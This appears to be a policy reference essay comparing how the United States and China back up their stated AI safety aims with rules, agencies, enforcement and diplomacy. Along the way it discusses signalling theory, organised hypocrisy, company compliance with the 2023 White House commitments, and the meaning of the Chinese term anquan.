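# AI safety statements and domestic practice in the United States and China compared

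## How AI safety policy is made in Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, have both said that advanced AI has to be safe, and both have domestic policies that fall short of what they said. This raises the question of whether China's government is unusually insincere about AI safety, or whether both governments compromise on their stated aims when safety conflicts with competing. The American record is a useful baseline for judging China's, especially since January 2025, when federal policy began to shift from safety requirements to removing obstacles to AI development.

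Xi Jinping and Donald Trump both commented on AI on 24 September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington. At the White House arrival ceremony, Xi said that China and the United States had the ability and the duty to manage AI for good and to keep its development "always under human control" (official text in Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). That morning, Trump had written on Truth Social that "Super Intelligence", his new name for AI, would be a big topic of the day, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice (quoted in Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

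Xi sounds more careful than Trump when their statements are compared, and The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) presented the day in roughly that way, but other evidence makes the contrast a little less clear. Earlier the same week, Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had met China's vice premier, and he said the US had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents bearing on national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). China's foreign ministry also quoted Trump as favouring more cooperation on AI in the closed talks. Stan noted that the White House had published no account by the next morning, so at that point Beijing was the only source for the quotation.

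Neither the speech nor the post changed what any AI company in either country has to do. Whether statements like these ever change those requirements depends on who has the power to turn them into rules, and that differs greatly between the two countries.

### Some terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Frontier risk is the risk of large-scale harm from such models, for instance if one helps someone plan a biological or cyber attack, or if people lose control of it. The cyber risk became concrete for Washington in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic said it was limiting the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), that announcement was a major reason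 the White House decided to back some safety measures after all.

Governments also worry about many other AI harms, including those from deepfakes and companion chatbots. A government can have strict rules on deepfakes and none on frontier risk, so it matters which of the two a law covers.

A rule is binding if someone can penalise a company for breaking it. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of several AI companies agreed on safety standards that include independent audits, but the agreement is not binding. The Straits Times called it a "voluntary safety pact" in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Companies may well keep their promise to protect their reputations or because they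 fear legislation, but the government cannot enforce it if they don't.

An executive order is a written directive from the US president. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), written for Congress's research service, explains that the Constitution does not mention such orders and that no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. The practice is generally accepted as part of the office, but an order's legal effect depends on the authority behind it.

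Pre-emption is federal action that overrides or blocks state laws. American states can pass their own AI laws, and a company that dislikes those laws has a reason to want the federal government to pre-empt them.

### Who can bind in Washington

An executive order mainly directs the agencies that answer to the president. To bind a private company, the president needs a power that the Constitution or a statute already grants. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the officials and agencies behind the US-China talks, mentions, for example, that the administration used export-control law in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model because it was concerned that adversaries could get around the model's safeguards. But the briefing finds that powers specific to frontier models, such as a power over their release, barely exist.

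The order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 shows what a president can do without such a power. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that in late May the White House had seemed ready to sign an almost identical draft and had invited AI executives, then abruptly postponed it. The White House itself is therefore one place where a US safety measure can be stopped.

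In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump sets deadlines for federal agencies. Within 30 days, the Treasury must set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. Within 60 days, several agencies must build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". This term is narrower than the ordinary "frontier model" because it depends only on cyber skills.

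Under the order, developers may voluntarily ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump included a clause stating that nothing in this section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Another section tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which is perhaps what Trump had in mind when he called the Justice Department the guardrail. Such prosecutions punish attackers after the fact without requiring anything of developers beforehand. The order also depends on available funds, which Congress controls.

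Three agencies matter most for what follows:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with the companies. It can make recommendations but cannot stop a release.
- The Treasury runs the clearinghouse. Because Bessent leads the trade negotiations with China, he also has a large part in the AI talks that grew out of them.
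- The National Security Agency, the electronic intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered".

Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in the US government. CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the government, but no regulatory power. The security agencies have more political weight, but their staff mostly know about networks and foreign adversaries, and know much less about testing a model for risks such as biological misuse or autonomous behaviour. The briefing identifies one exception, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, which has run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risk since April 2024.

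Congress could settle all this with a statute, and two drafts from 2026 suggest how much further a statute could go than an order. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed pre-empting state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state laws, impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Trump's order gives no one the authority to block a model.

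Bills stall easily, though. At the end of September, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a weak one about electricity costs. The Democrats then won both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks their victory could bring a federal standard, but expects the patchwork of state laws to continue.

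That patchwork exists because states can bind companies when Washington does not. In December 2025, Trump signed an order on pre-empting state AI laws. *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*, a client note from the law firm Lathrop GPM, treats it as the forerunner of the June order. But a president cannot strike down a state law by executive order alone; he needs Congress, a court, or an agency acting under an existing statute.

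A president can immediately revoke a predecessor's executive orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* traces one policy through three administrations. George W. Bush revoked an order of Bill Clinton's in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's replacement in January 2009. The reversal on AI was quicker. Joe Biden signed an order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Statutes are much harder to change because the Constitution does not let a president repeal or amend them alone, as the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS* notes, quoting the same research service. The durability of an American promise about AI safety therefore depends largely on its legal form, and since 2023 the federal promises on frontier risk have mostly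 taken the less durable forms.

### Who can bind in Beijing

In China, the Communist Party's leadership sets the direction and the state carries it out. Xi heads both. Below him, Party commissions supervise the government bodies that work on AI, and the State Council, China's cabinet, runs the ministries. Xi's remark at the White House has no more legal force than Trump's post. Still, Chinese officials have good reason to treat what Xi says as an instruction, while members of the US Congress have no such reason to treat a president's words that way.

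That does not make China's system a single chain of command. Asia Society calls it "fragmented by design": Xi has spread the AI portfolio across several senior leaders. Cai Qi, his chief of staff, holds a post on the commission above the internet regulator. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, oversees science and technology policy. These are the bodies a reader will meet most often:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of AI services offered to the public. It writes most of the AI rules and runs the filing system that services have to clear. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department.
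- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the AI industry, and also has a hand in standards and in the rules on ethics review.
- TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes technical standards and safety frameworks.
- The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad. It lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the other bodies.
- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of research institutions that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The network does no testing itself, though several of its members do.

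The foreign ministry's role is the easiest for foreigners to misread, because most of what they hear comes from it. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, announced in May 2026 that Xi and Trump had agreed to government talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The ministry can promise to talk about risk, but it cannot order a Chinese laboratory to test a model. No other Chinese body has both the job of evaluating frontier risk and the authority to act on the result, so the gap between expertise and authority that Asia Society describes exists in Beijing as well.

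Chinese AI rules differ in legal force, and English-language coverage often fails to distinguish them. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, divides them into statutes, administrative measures and technical standards. The national legislature passes statutes, and those that matter for AI are general laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Under these laws, the CAC and other regulators issue administrative measures, which bind companies and usually cover one technology at a time. Technical standards set out more detailed requirements. Those numbered GB are mandatory, while those numbered GB/T are only recommended, though regulators often consult them when judging whether a company has complied.

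China's rules on labelling AI-generated content have progressed from initial provisions to a mandatory standard and nationwide enforcement. After deepfakes and cloned voices became easy to mass-produce in 2021 and 2022, regulators issued provisions, in force from 2023, that require providers to label synthetic media. Broader measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and require both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies how to implement these labels. In April 2026 the CAC began a nationwide enforcement campaign whose targets included missing labels.

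TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The framework is the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks. Version 2.0 covers loss of control and the misuse of AI in cyber attacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. So far the framework is not binding, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. Its contents would become binding only if a regulator wrote them into measures or the standards authority issued them as a mandatory standard. Legal 500 credits the framework with influencing later measures and standards, but nothing obliges a regulator to make its contents binding, and there is no deadline for doing so.

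China's statutes contain even less on AI safety. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law commits the state to supporting AI innovation and strengthening risk prevention and supervision, but sets no detailed duties for companies. The legislature put AI on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft of an AI law. Drafts written by scholars are circulating, including one that includes licences for high-risk AI, but they have no legal effect.

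It is also harder to find out why a Chinese measure has stalled. When an American bill fails or a president shelves an order, reporters can usually name the people who objected. In China, the most powerful participants, including the security services, rarely speak publicly about AI. When a framework goes unused for two years, outsiders can't easily tell whether someone blocked it, regulators are still working on it, or no one ever meant it to be binding.

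### Main dates

Asia Society and Legal 500 between them date most of the main turning points.

- 2023: Chinese regulators issue the country's first rules for generative AI services offered to the public.
- October 2023: Biden signs an executive order on AI safety, and China launches its Global AI Governance Initiative.
- May 2024: US and Chinese officials hold their first government talks on AI, in Geneva.
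- September 2024: TC260 publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework.
- November 2024: Biden and Xi affirm that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's order.
- February 2025: Chinese research institutions unveil CnAISDA.
- June 2025: The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI.
- September 2025: China's labelling measures take effect, and TC260 publishes version 2.0 of its framework.
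- December 2025: Trump signs an order on pre-empting state AI laws.
- April 2026: Anthropic limits the release of Mythos Preview, and the CAC begins its enforcement campaign.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to hold government talks on AI.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs the order that creates voluntary pre-release access to frontier models.
- July 2026: China launches the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries.
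- 24 September 2026: Xi and Trump meet at the White House.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and AI company heads sign a voluntary safety accord.
- November 2026: The Democrats win both chambers of Congress, with control from January 2027.

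## What counts as a gap between words and practice

Washington and Beijing have said so much about AI since 2023 that a critic can find a statement to contradict almost anything either government has done. A fair comparison needs a narrower idea of falling short. A gap, for this purpose, is the distance between what a government has said it will do, or wants done, about AI safety and what its rules, budgets and conduct do. Gaps come in four kinds:

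- **A promise not kept.** A government says it will test every frontier model before release, and companies go on releasing untested ones.
- **A promise withdrawn.** Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI safety.
- **A promise kept only where it is cheap.** A government makes companies publish what their models can do, which most of them want to do anyway, and drops the requirement that would delay a launch.
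- **A public position that differs from private diplomacy.** Trump's post about leaving AI where it is came days after Bessent had proposed incident notifications to China.

A government's private diplomacy can be better or worse than its public statements suggest. Bessent's proposal was more cautious than Trump's post, so anyone who read only the post would have underestimated what the US government was prepared to do.

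### Gaps, inconsistency, hypocrisy and insincerity

Inconsistency, gap, hypocrisy and insincerity are different charges, though people often use the words interchangeably. A government is inconsistent when two things it says or does conflict, for example when one ministry calls for caution while another subsidises faster development. A gap is an inconsistency between what a government says and what it does. Hypocrisy is a gap from which the government benefits, because it wins support by professing a standard that it regularly breaks. A government is insincere when it states an aim it does not hold or does not intend to act on.

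Insincerity is the hardest of these to show because it concerns what people think. Leaked minutes or a secret instruction to ignore a published rule might show it. A gap alone does not, since governments also fail to do things they meant to do, as when a legislature refuses the money or a crisis takes over the agenda. A government may also keep an insincere promise because a court forces it to.

A comparison has to consider how much protection each government actually provides, because comparing gaps alone would favor governments that promise little. A government that promises little and does little isn't hypocritical, but its citizens are no safer. If one country promises ten safety measures and enforces three, while another promises and enforces none, the first has the larger gap but the better protection. A government can also close a gap just by withdrawing its promises, as the United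 States did with some of its own in 2025.

A change of government can end a promise without anyone having been insincere. Biden may well have meant his order, and Trump never promised to keep it, but a foreign government that relied on the order is still worse off when it is withdrawn. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the US could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, calls this the "type shift" problem. Formal models of signalling usually assume that a state's type, meaning its hidden aims, stays fixed. But officials leave, and those who stay change their minds, so a promise that would be credible from a government with fixed aims may convince nobody. China has had the same leader since 2012, so a change of leader can't explain a lapsed Chinese promise. The lapse is therefore somewhat stronger evidence about the people who made the promise.

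A government's words and practice can also differ because its ministries disagree. Brunsson (1986), in *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, pointed out that an organisation can contradict itself without any of its members doing so, because different departments produce its words and its actions. China's foreign ministry may sincerely want frontier models tested while its industry ministry sincerely wants them released. The same could be true of CAISI and the White House. This excuse gets weaker with time, though, because someone above the ministries can usually settle the dispute, and a leader who leaves it unsettled for years has in effect chosen to let the contradiction continue.

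### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists and political scientists study when to believe someone who has a reason to mislead. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* gives the usual definition of cheap talk, which is communication where the listener cannot verify the information and the speaker can lie without a direct penalty. Most speeches about AI safety come close to meeting this definition.

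In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled how much information cheap talk can convey. A sender knows a value that a receiver does not and sends a message about it, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel proved that a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's will not report the exact value, but will divide the range of possible values into intervals and reveal only which interval contains the true one.

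A simple example shows why. Suppose one government knows how dangerous the next AI models will be, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A rival government must choose how cautious to be and wants its caution to match the danger. The informed government wants the rival to be 0.1 more cautious than that, because it benefits when the rival moves more slowly. Each government's loss grows with the square of the difference between the rival's caution and the level that government wants.

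The rival can't trust exact reports here, because it knows the informed government would always be tempted to exaggerate. It can still trust a message that the danger is "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". The rival answers the first with a caution of 0.15 and the second with 0.65, the midpoints of the two intervals. If the danger is exactly 0.3, the informed government wants a caution of 0.4, which is halfway between the two answers, so it has no preference between the messages. At every other value it does best by sending the true one. But if the bias grows from 0.1 to 0.25 or more, the rival can't trust even these rough messages and ignores whatever it hears.

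Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two extreme cases. The sender can reveal everything if both sides want exactly the same thing, but talk is worth no more to either side than babbling if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

If the US and China behave like this, their safety statements should be vague where they compete and more informative where they fear the same thing. The nuclear affirmation of November 2024 addresses a shared fear, since both sides would suffer from an accidental launch. The phrase "always under human control" is vague enough to fit almost any policy. That vagueness is weak evidence of insincerity, because an honest government with its own interests would also be vague. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, used a model of crisis bargaining to argue that costless statements can still change how even adversaries see each other's intentions.

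*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can make a statement more credible. A leader can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or tie hands by making a public commitment that will bring punishment at home if the leader backs down. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. He called it a puzzle that this reasoning does not seem to hold in every real case.

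In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that Fearon's two signals differ in whether the sender takes a loss now or later, and in whether that loss depends on whether the sender keeps its word, which together give four types of signal. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI in a 2023 brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the examples below are theirs.

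| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only after breaking its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever happens next | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever happens | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | Now, but keeping its word can offset them | Investment in models that people can interpret |

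In Quek's experiments, all four types of cost made a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. A modest safety budget may therefore do little to persuade a rival.

The table's example of tied hands is also weaker than it looks. Breaking a public commitment to test models hurts a leader only if an audience minds. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the US seemed to gain from it. They add that powerful AI could bring advantages so large that today's penalties would look trivial in comparison.

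Drawing mainly on Cold War crises, Reiter (2025) argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that states avoid tying their hands and prefer commitments they can get out of, because being dragged into the wrong war would be so damaging. If states behave the same way on AI, we would expect both governments to favour voluntary accords, revocable orders and recommended standards, even when they don't plan to deceive anyone. Much of what Washington and Beijing have adopted on frontier risk seems to fit this pattern.

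### Organised hypocrisy and decoupling

A government has to satisfy many groups that want incompatible things. AI companies want speed, security officials want to beat the other country, and parts of the public want protection. The models of cheap talk and costly signals leave out this conflict because they treat a government as a single speaker with one audience.

Brunsson argued that organisations in this position can offer talk to one group, decisions to another and products to a third. In one of his cases, voters in a Swedish city wanted many large investments, but the city had money for only one. Before an election, the leading politicians ranked a new school first on a list of 44 projects and campaigned on building it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, they ranked it next to last. The following year's budget contained four other projects, and the city carried out only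 one of them, a new town hall.

Brunsson thought that talking in one direction makes it easier to act in the opposite direction. A government racing to build AI would then have more reason to speak about safety than a government that is not. If so, a long record of safety speeches is poor evidence of safety policy.

Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, applied Brunsson's idea to international politics, where it is commonly called organised hypocrisy. States profess the principle of non-intervention and have broken it for centuries, yet the principle has survived. He argued that this happens because states endorse conflicting norms, such as universal human rights and non-intervention, and because they usually put power and interest ahead of principle. The problem is worse abroad than at home because foreign and domestic audiences hold different norms. He wrote that organised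 hypocrisy is "irresistible" for leaders who answer to several constituencies.

Applied to AI, this would mean that both governments keep professing safety and breaking their own standard without giving it up. That is plausible, but if hypocrisy is normal for states, finding it in China shows little about China in particular. An accuser has to show that China's gap is larger than usual or of a worse kind. The United States provides a baseline for that comparison, though showing that a failing is common doesn't excuse it.

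Brunsson wrote that a one-party state tries to avoid building conflict into its structure, even when the demands on it conflict. Chinese statements might therefore be more uniform than American ones and reveal less about disagreements inside the government. The division of AI policy among several Chinese leaders and ministries suggests that such disagreements do exist.

Decoupling is an older idea, that organisations separate their formal structure from their daily work when the first gets in the way of the second. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, observed that organisations in the same field tend to have similar formal structures but differ a good deal in practice. They argued that organisations set up offices, programmes and procedures because the law, the professions or public opinion expect them, and gain legitimacy and money from having them, whether or not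 they work. To keep structure and work separate, an organisation keeps its goals vague, treats inspections as a formality and avoids collecting data on results. Hospitals, they wrote, "try to ignore information on cure rates".

AI safety bodies could easily go the same way, spreading from country to country under similar names but having little influence over which models are released. CAISI, which cannot stop a release, and CnAISDA, which does no testing itself, both fit this description so far. But Meyer and Rowan did not think decoupling was a fraud. People in such organisations do act in good faith, and this often leads them to make things work behind the scenes. An institute that a government founded partly for show can employ people who mean what they say, and it may gain real influence over time.

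### The four tests

These theories give reasons for looking past speeches, but they don't say what to look at. The four tests are this reference's own yardstick, and other analysts might well choose different ones:

1. **Rule.** Is there a binding rule?
2. **Resources.** Are there staff and money to carry it out?
3. **Enforcement.** Has anyone applied the rule to a company that broke it?
4. **Cost.** Does the government keep to the aim when that means giving something up, such as a faster release, an export sale or a lead over its rival?

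The most direct test of a government's sincerity is whether it will make a large sacrifice for safety. A government that doesn't care about frontier safety could still publish a rule, fund an office and fine a few small companies, because it gives up little by doing so, but it would not hold back its best company's best model. Some arrangements that work now have not yet faced this test. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, expects voluntary information-sharing between AI companies and the US government to become insufficient as transparency gets more expensive for the companies.

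Combining the results into a single score would hide what each country lacks. A country with a strict rule and no inspectors has a different problem from one with capable inspectors and no rule, but both would get "one out of four." An analyst also has to apply each test to one harm at a time, such as deepfakes or biological risk.

Secrecy limits what the tests can show, because either government may be doing more or less than it appears to outsiders. The problem is probably worse for China, which has fewer leaks and no hostile legislature demanding documents. A lack of evidence about China therefore deserves less weight than a lack of evidence about the United States.

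The results of the tests also depend on when they are applied. China's labelling rules took several years to reach nationwide enforcement, so anyone who had applied the tests in 2023 would have recorded a failure on enforcement that turned out to be a delay. No fixed deadline separates a slow government from an unwilling one, but it is reasonable to ask whether a measure has progressed at all, and whether the same government moves faster on AI matters it cares about more.

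The choice of statements may be the most serious limit, because it can decide the result in advance. Comparing Xi's loftiest speech with China's weakest rule produces a very large gap, while treating Trump's post about the Justice Department as the American promise produces almost none. A fair comparison uses statements of similar rank, made to similar audiences at about the same time. It also separates a promise to act ("we will test") from a wish that the world would act ("AI should be safe"), since breaking a promise is a clearer failure than not acting on a wish.

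### A worked example: the White House commitments

Researchers have measured one gap between AI safety promises and practice in unusual detail, although companies rather than governments made the promises. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well all 16 had kept them.

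The researchers first split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. One indicator was "protect children", and another was having a programme to detect insider threats. For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, they looked for evidence published by the company itself by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every pair separately and agreed on 363 of them, about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

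The average company scored 53%. OpenAI did best with 83.3% and Apple worst with 13.3%, which is four indicators out of 30. The averages for the eight commitments were far apart:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | 35% |
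| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. The commitment to protect them scored lowest by either figure that Wang and colleagues give, 17% in their abstract or 22.9% in their results. The figures differ because the data company Palantir has full marks in their score table but is listed in their introduction among the companies that scored zero.

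High scores need to be read as carefully as low ones. Many companies earned full marks on watermarking because they make no audio or image models to watermark. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only five received credit in the score table for reporting safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shared non-public risk information with the government. It looks a lot like companies kept the promises that were easy to keep. The companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September 2023, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signers were already working in roughly the way the commitments described. If so, the promises changed less than the scores suggest.

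A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, which does not prove that the company broke it. Companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and describing how they protect model weights can help someone steal the weights. In other respects the scoring was generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

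The scores are even more limited as evidence about the US government. A company may keep a promise for commercial reasons even if the government doesn't care, or break it despite the government's strong efforts to make it comply. As CSET notes, AI companies' incentives may differ from those of the country where they are headquartered. The scores also stop at the end of 2024, so they don't cover the 2025 turn.

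The design of the commitments is better evidence about the government, because the White House was responsible for it. When it announced the commitments, the White House said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", but according to Wang and colleagues it set up no mechanism to monitor compliance. The wording was also so vague that the researchers had to create their own standard for what counted as keeping a promise. The commitments therefore fail the rule and enforcement tests, regardless of what the companies did afterwards.

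Foreign governments may not make this distinction between a company and its state. Chinese military researchers reacting to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program built by Google's DeepMind, consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power, according to research cited by Patell and Guest. Observers in Beijing could likewise read a poor score for American companies as proof that Washington never meant what it said, and Americans could make the same mistake about a Chinese laboratory.

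## What each government means by AI safety

An apparent gap between statements and practice can also come from translation. If a Chinese official promises *anquan* (安全) and an English-language newspaper prints "safety", readers may expect tests of whether AI models will help with biological weapons. When they find tests for political slogans instead, they may conclude that China broke its word. Measuring how well each government kept its promise therefore requires first establishing what it promised.

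### One Chinese word for safety and security

Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same"), complains that Chinese engineers have long used *anquan* for both safety and security. Zhao, who works on cyber security at Wuhan University, says safety means that a system does not harm its surroundings, and security means that threats in the surroundings do not harm the system. A self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian because its sensors are poor has a safety problem, while a car that someone can hack has a security problem, which may then cause a crash. Zhao writes that Chinese researchers know the difference but have to explain it each time because they have no settled terms for it. Zhao proposes that technical writers use another word, *anbao*, for security.

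*Anquan* also has a political meaning. China's 2015 National Security Law defines state security partly as the absence of threats to "the state's power to govern", according to Decoding China, a guide to Chinese political terms. The definition also covers territorial integrity and the welfare of the people. An official in charge of *anquan* might therefore deal with a model that gives bad medical advice, hackers who want to steal the model, surveillance, or chatbots that criticise the Communist Party.

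Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security", and they don't always choose the same word. China's main national standard for generative AI gives its own English title as "Basic security requirements". CSET's full translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), mostly uses "safety" because the text deals more with accidents than with deliberate sabotage.

### What Chinese AI services have to be tested for

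That standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Like other GB/T standards, it is only recommended, but it supports the CAC's filing system. An appendix lists 31 "safety risks", and developers have to write test questions for all of them.

| Group of risks | Number | Examples | Minimum questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, harming the national image, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
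| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets | 20 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, defamation, harm to health | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Gross errors or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

The question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, and developers must update it every month. At least 90% of the sampled output must be free of all 31 risks. Developers also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination.

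The standard requires 500 questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second set has to cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a model can't pass by refusing to talk about politics at all.

Much of the list covers risks that regulators elsewhere also recognise. Commenting on a similar list in a 2024 forerunner, CSET noted that other countries widely recognise risks such as bias and leaks of personal data, whereas the guidelines on Chinese politics and history are specific to China's censored internet. A draft standard on training data also combines shared concerns with ones specific to China. The draft's definition of safety and security includes both people's physical safety and censorship of content that criticises Party rule, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence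 Pre-Training*.

The 31 risks do not include weapons of mass destruction or loss of control over AI, so a company can pass all of these tests without anyone checking its model for frontier risk.

### What a map of words can show

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, argue that the United States, the European Union and China govern different things under the same name. They mapped which words occur near each other in official texts from 2023 to 2025, among them Biden's AI order, the EU's AI Act and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A program slid a window of 15 words along each text and recorded which words appeared in it together. For each pair of words *x* and *y*, it then calculated

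$$\text{NPMI}(x,y) = \frac{\log_2 \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}}{-\log_2 P(x,y)}$$

where *P* is the share of windows that contain a word, or both words. The result lies between −1 and 1, and anything above 0 means that the pair occurs together more often than chance would predict. Guo and Zhang dropped the weak pairs and treated the others as links in a network.

*Anquan* had the highest degree centrality in the Chinese network, at 0.286. Degree centrality is the share of the other words in a network that a word is linked to. The published values are all multiples of 1/49, which implies that each network has 50 words and that *anquan* is linked to 14 of the other 49. Its closest neighbour was "stability" (0.242). The closest neighbour of "safety" was "robustness" (0.383) in the American texts and "health" (0.517) in the European ones. Guo and Zhang call *anquan* a "super-node" that bridges technical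 and political language.

The researchers' figures support a weaker claim. "Safety" also scores 0.286 in both the American and the European networks. *Anquan* differs only in rank, because six words in the American network, including "risk" and "privacy", have more links than "safety". *Anquan* also covers the meanings of both "safety" and "security", but it has no more links than one of those words alone, and "security" has 12 links in each of the Western networks. Betweenness, which counts how often a word lies on the shortest path between two others, is a better measure of a bridge. *Anquan* has a betweenness score of 0.051, while "algorithm" scores 0.286. The researchers also kept some links to chosen words, such as "AI" and "safety", that their filter would otherwise have removed, which may have raised those words' scores.

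The American result looks especially fragile. A word that occurs once falls into 15 overlapping windows, and "robustness" appears in exactly 15 windows of the American texts. The claim that Americans treat safety as an engineering property therefore seems to rest largely on one mention of "robustness" and, by the same calculation, one of "reliability". "Stability" appears in 135 Chinese windows, or about nine mentions, and *anquan* appears in 128 of those windows. Nine mentions is still a small number, but it's decent evidence that Chinese officials write about *anquan* and social stability together.

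A network like this can show which ideas officials mention together, but not what they intend or enforce. Guo and Zhang accept that practice may differ from the texts. Their broader conclusion, that the three governments lack a shared object to coordinate on, needs evidence about specific risks, which a count of neighbouring words doesn't provide.

### What a close reading found

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examines specific risks using 44 documents read in their original languages. The researchers collected 30 documents from China and 14 from the US in April 2024, and 16 of the 44 came from companies. They went through the documents line by line and tagged 430 passages by the risk or type of governance each discussed. Two of the researchers then independently judged how far the countries agreed on each topic.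 They settled differences by discussion and did not calculate a formal measure of agreement between coders.

An overlap counted as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there were also key differences, and weak if most of it diverged.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, bringing interested groups together |
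| Moderate | Lack of robustness, bias, unexplainable models, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Outside audits, licensing or registration, watermarks, model evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, controls on data and computing power, liability, pilot schemes |

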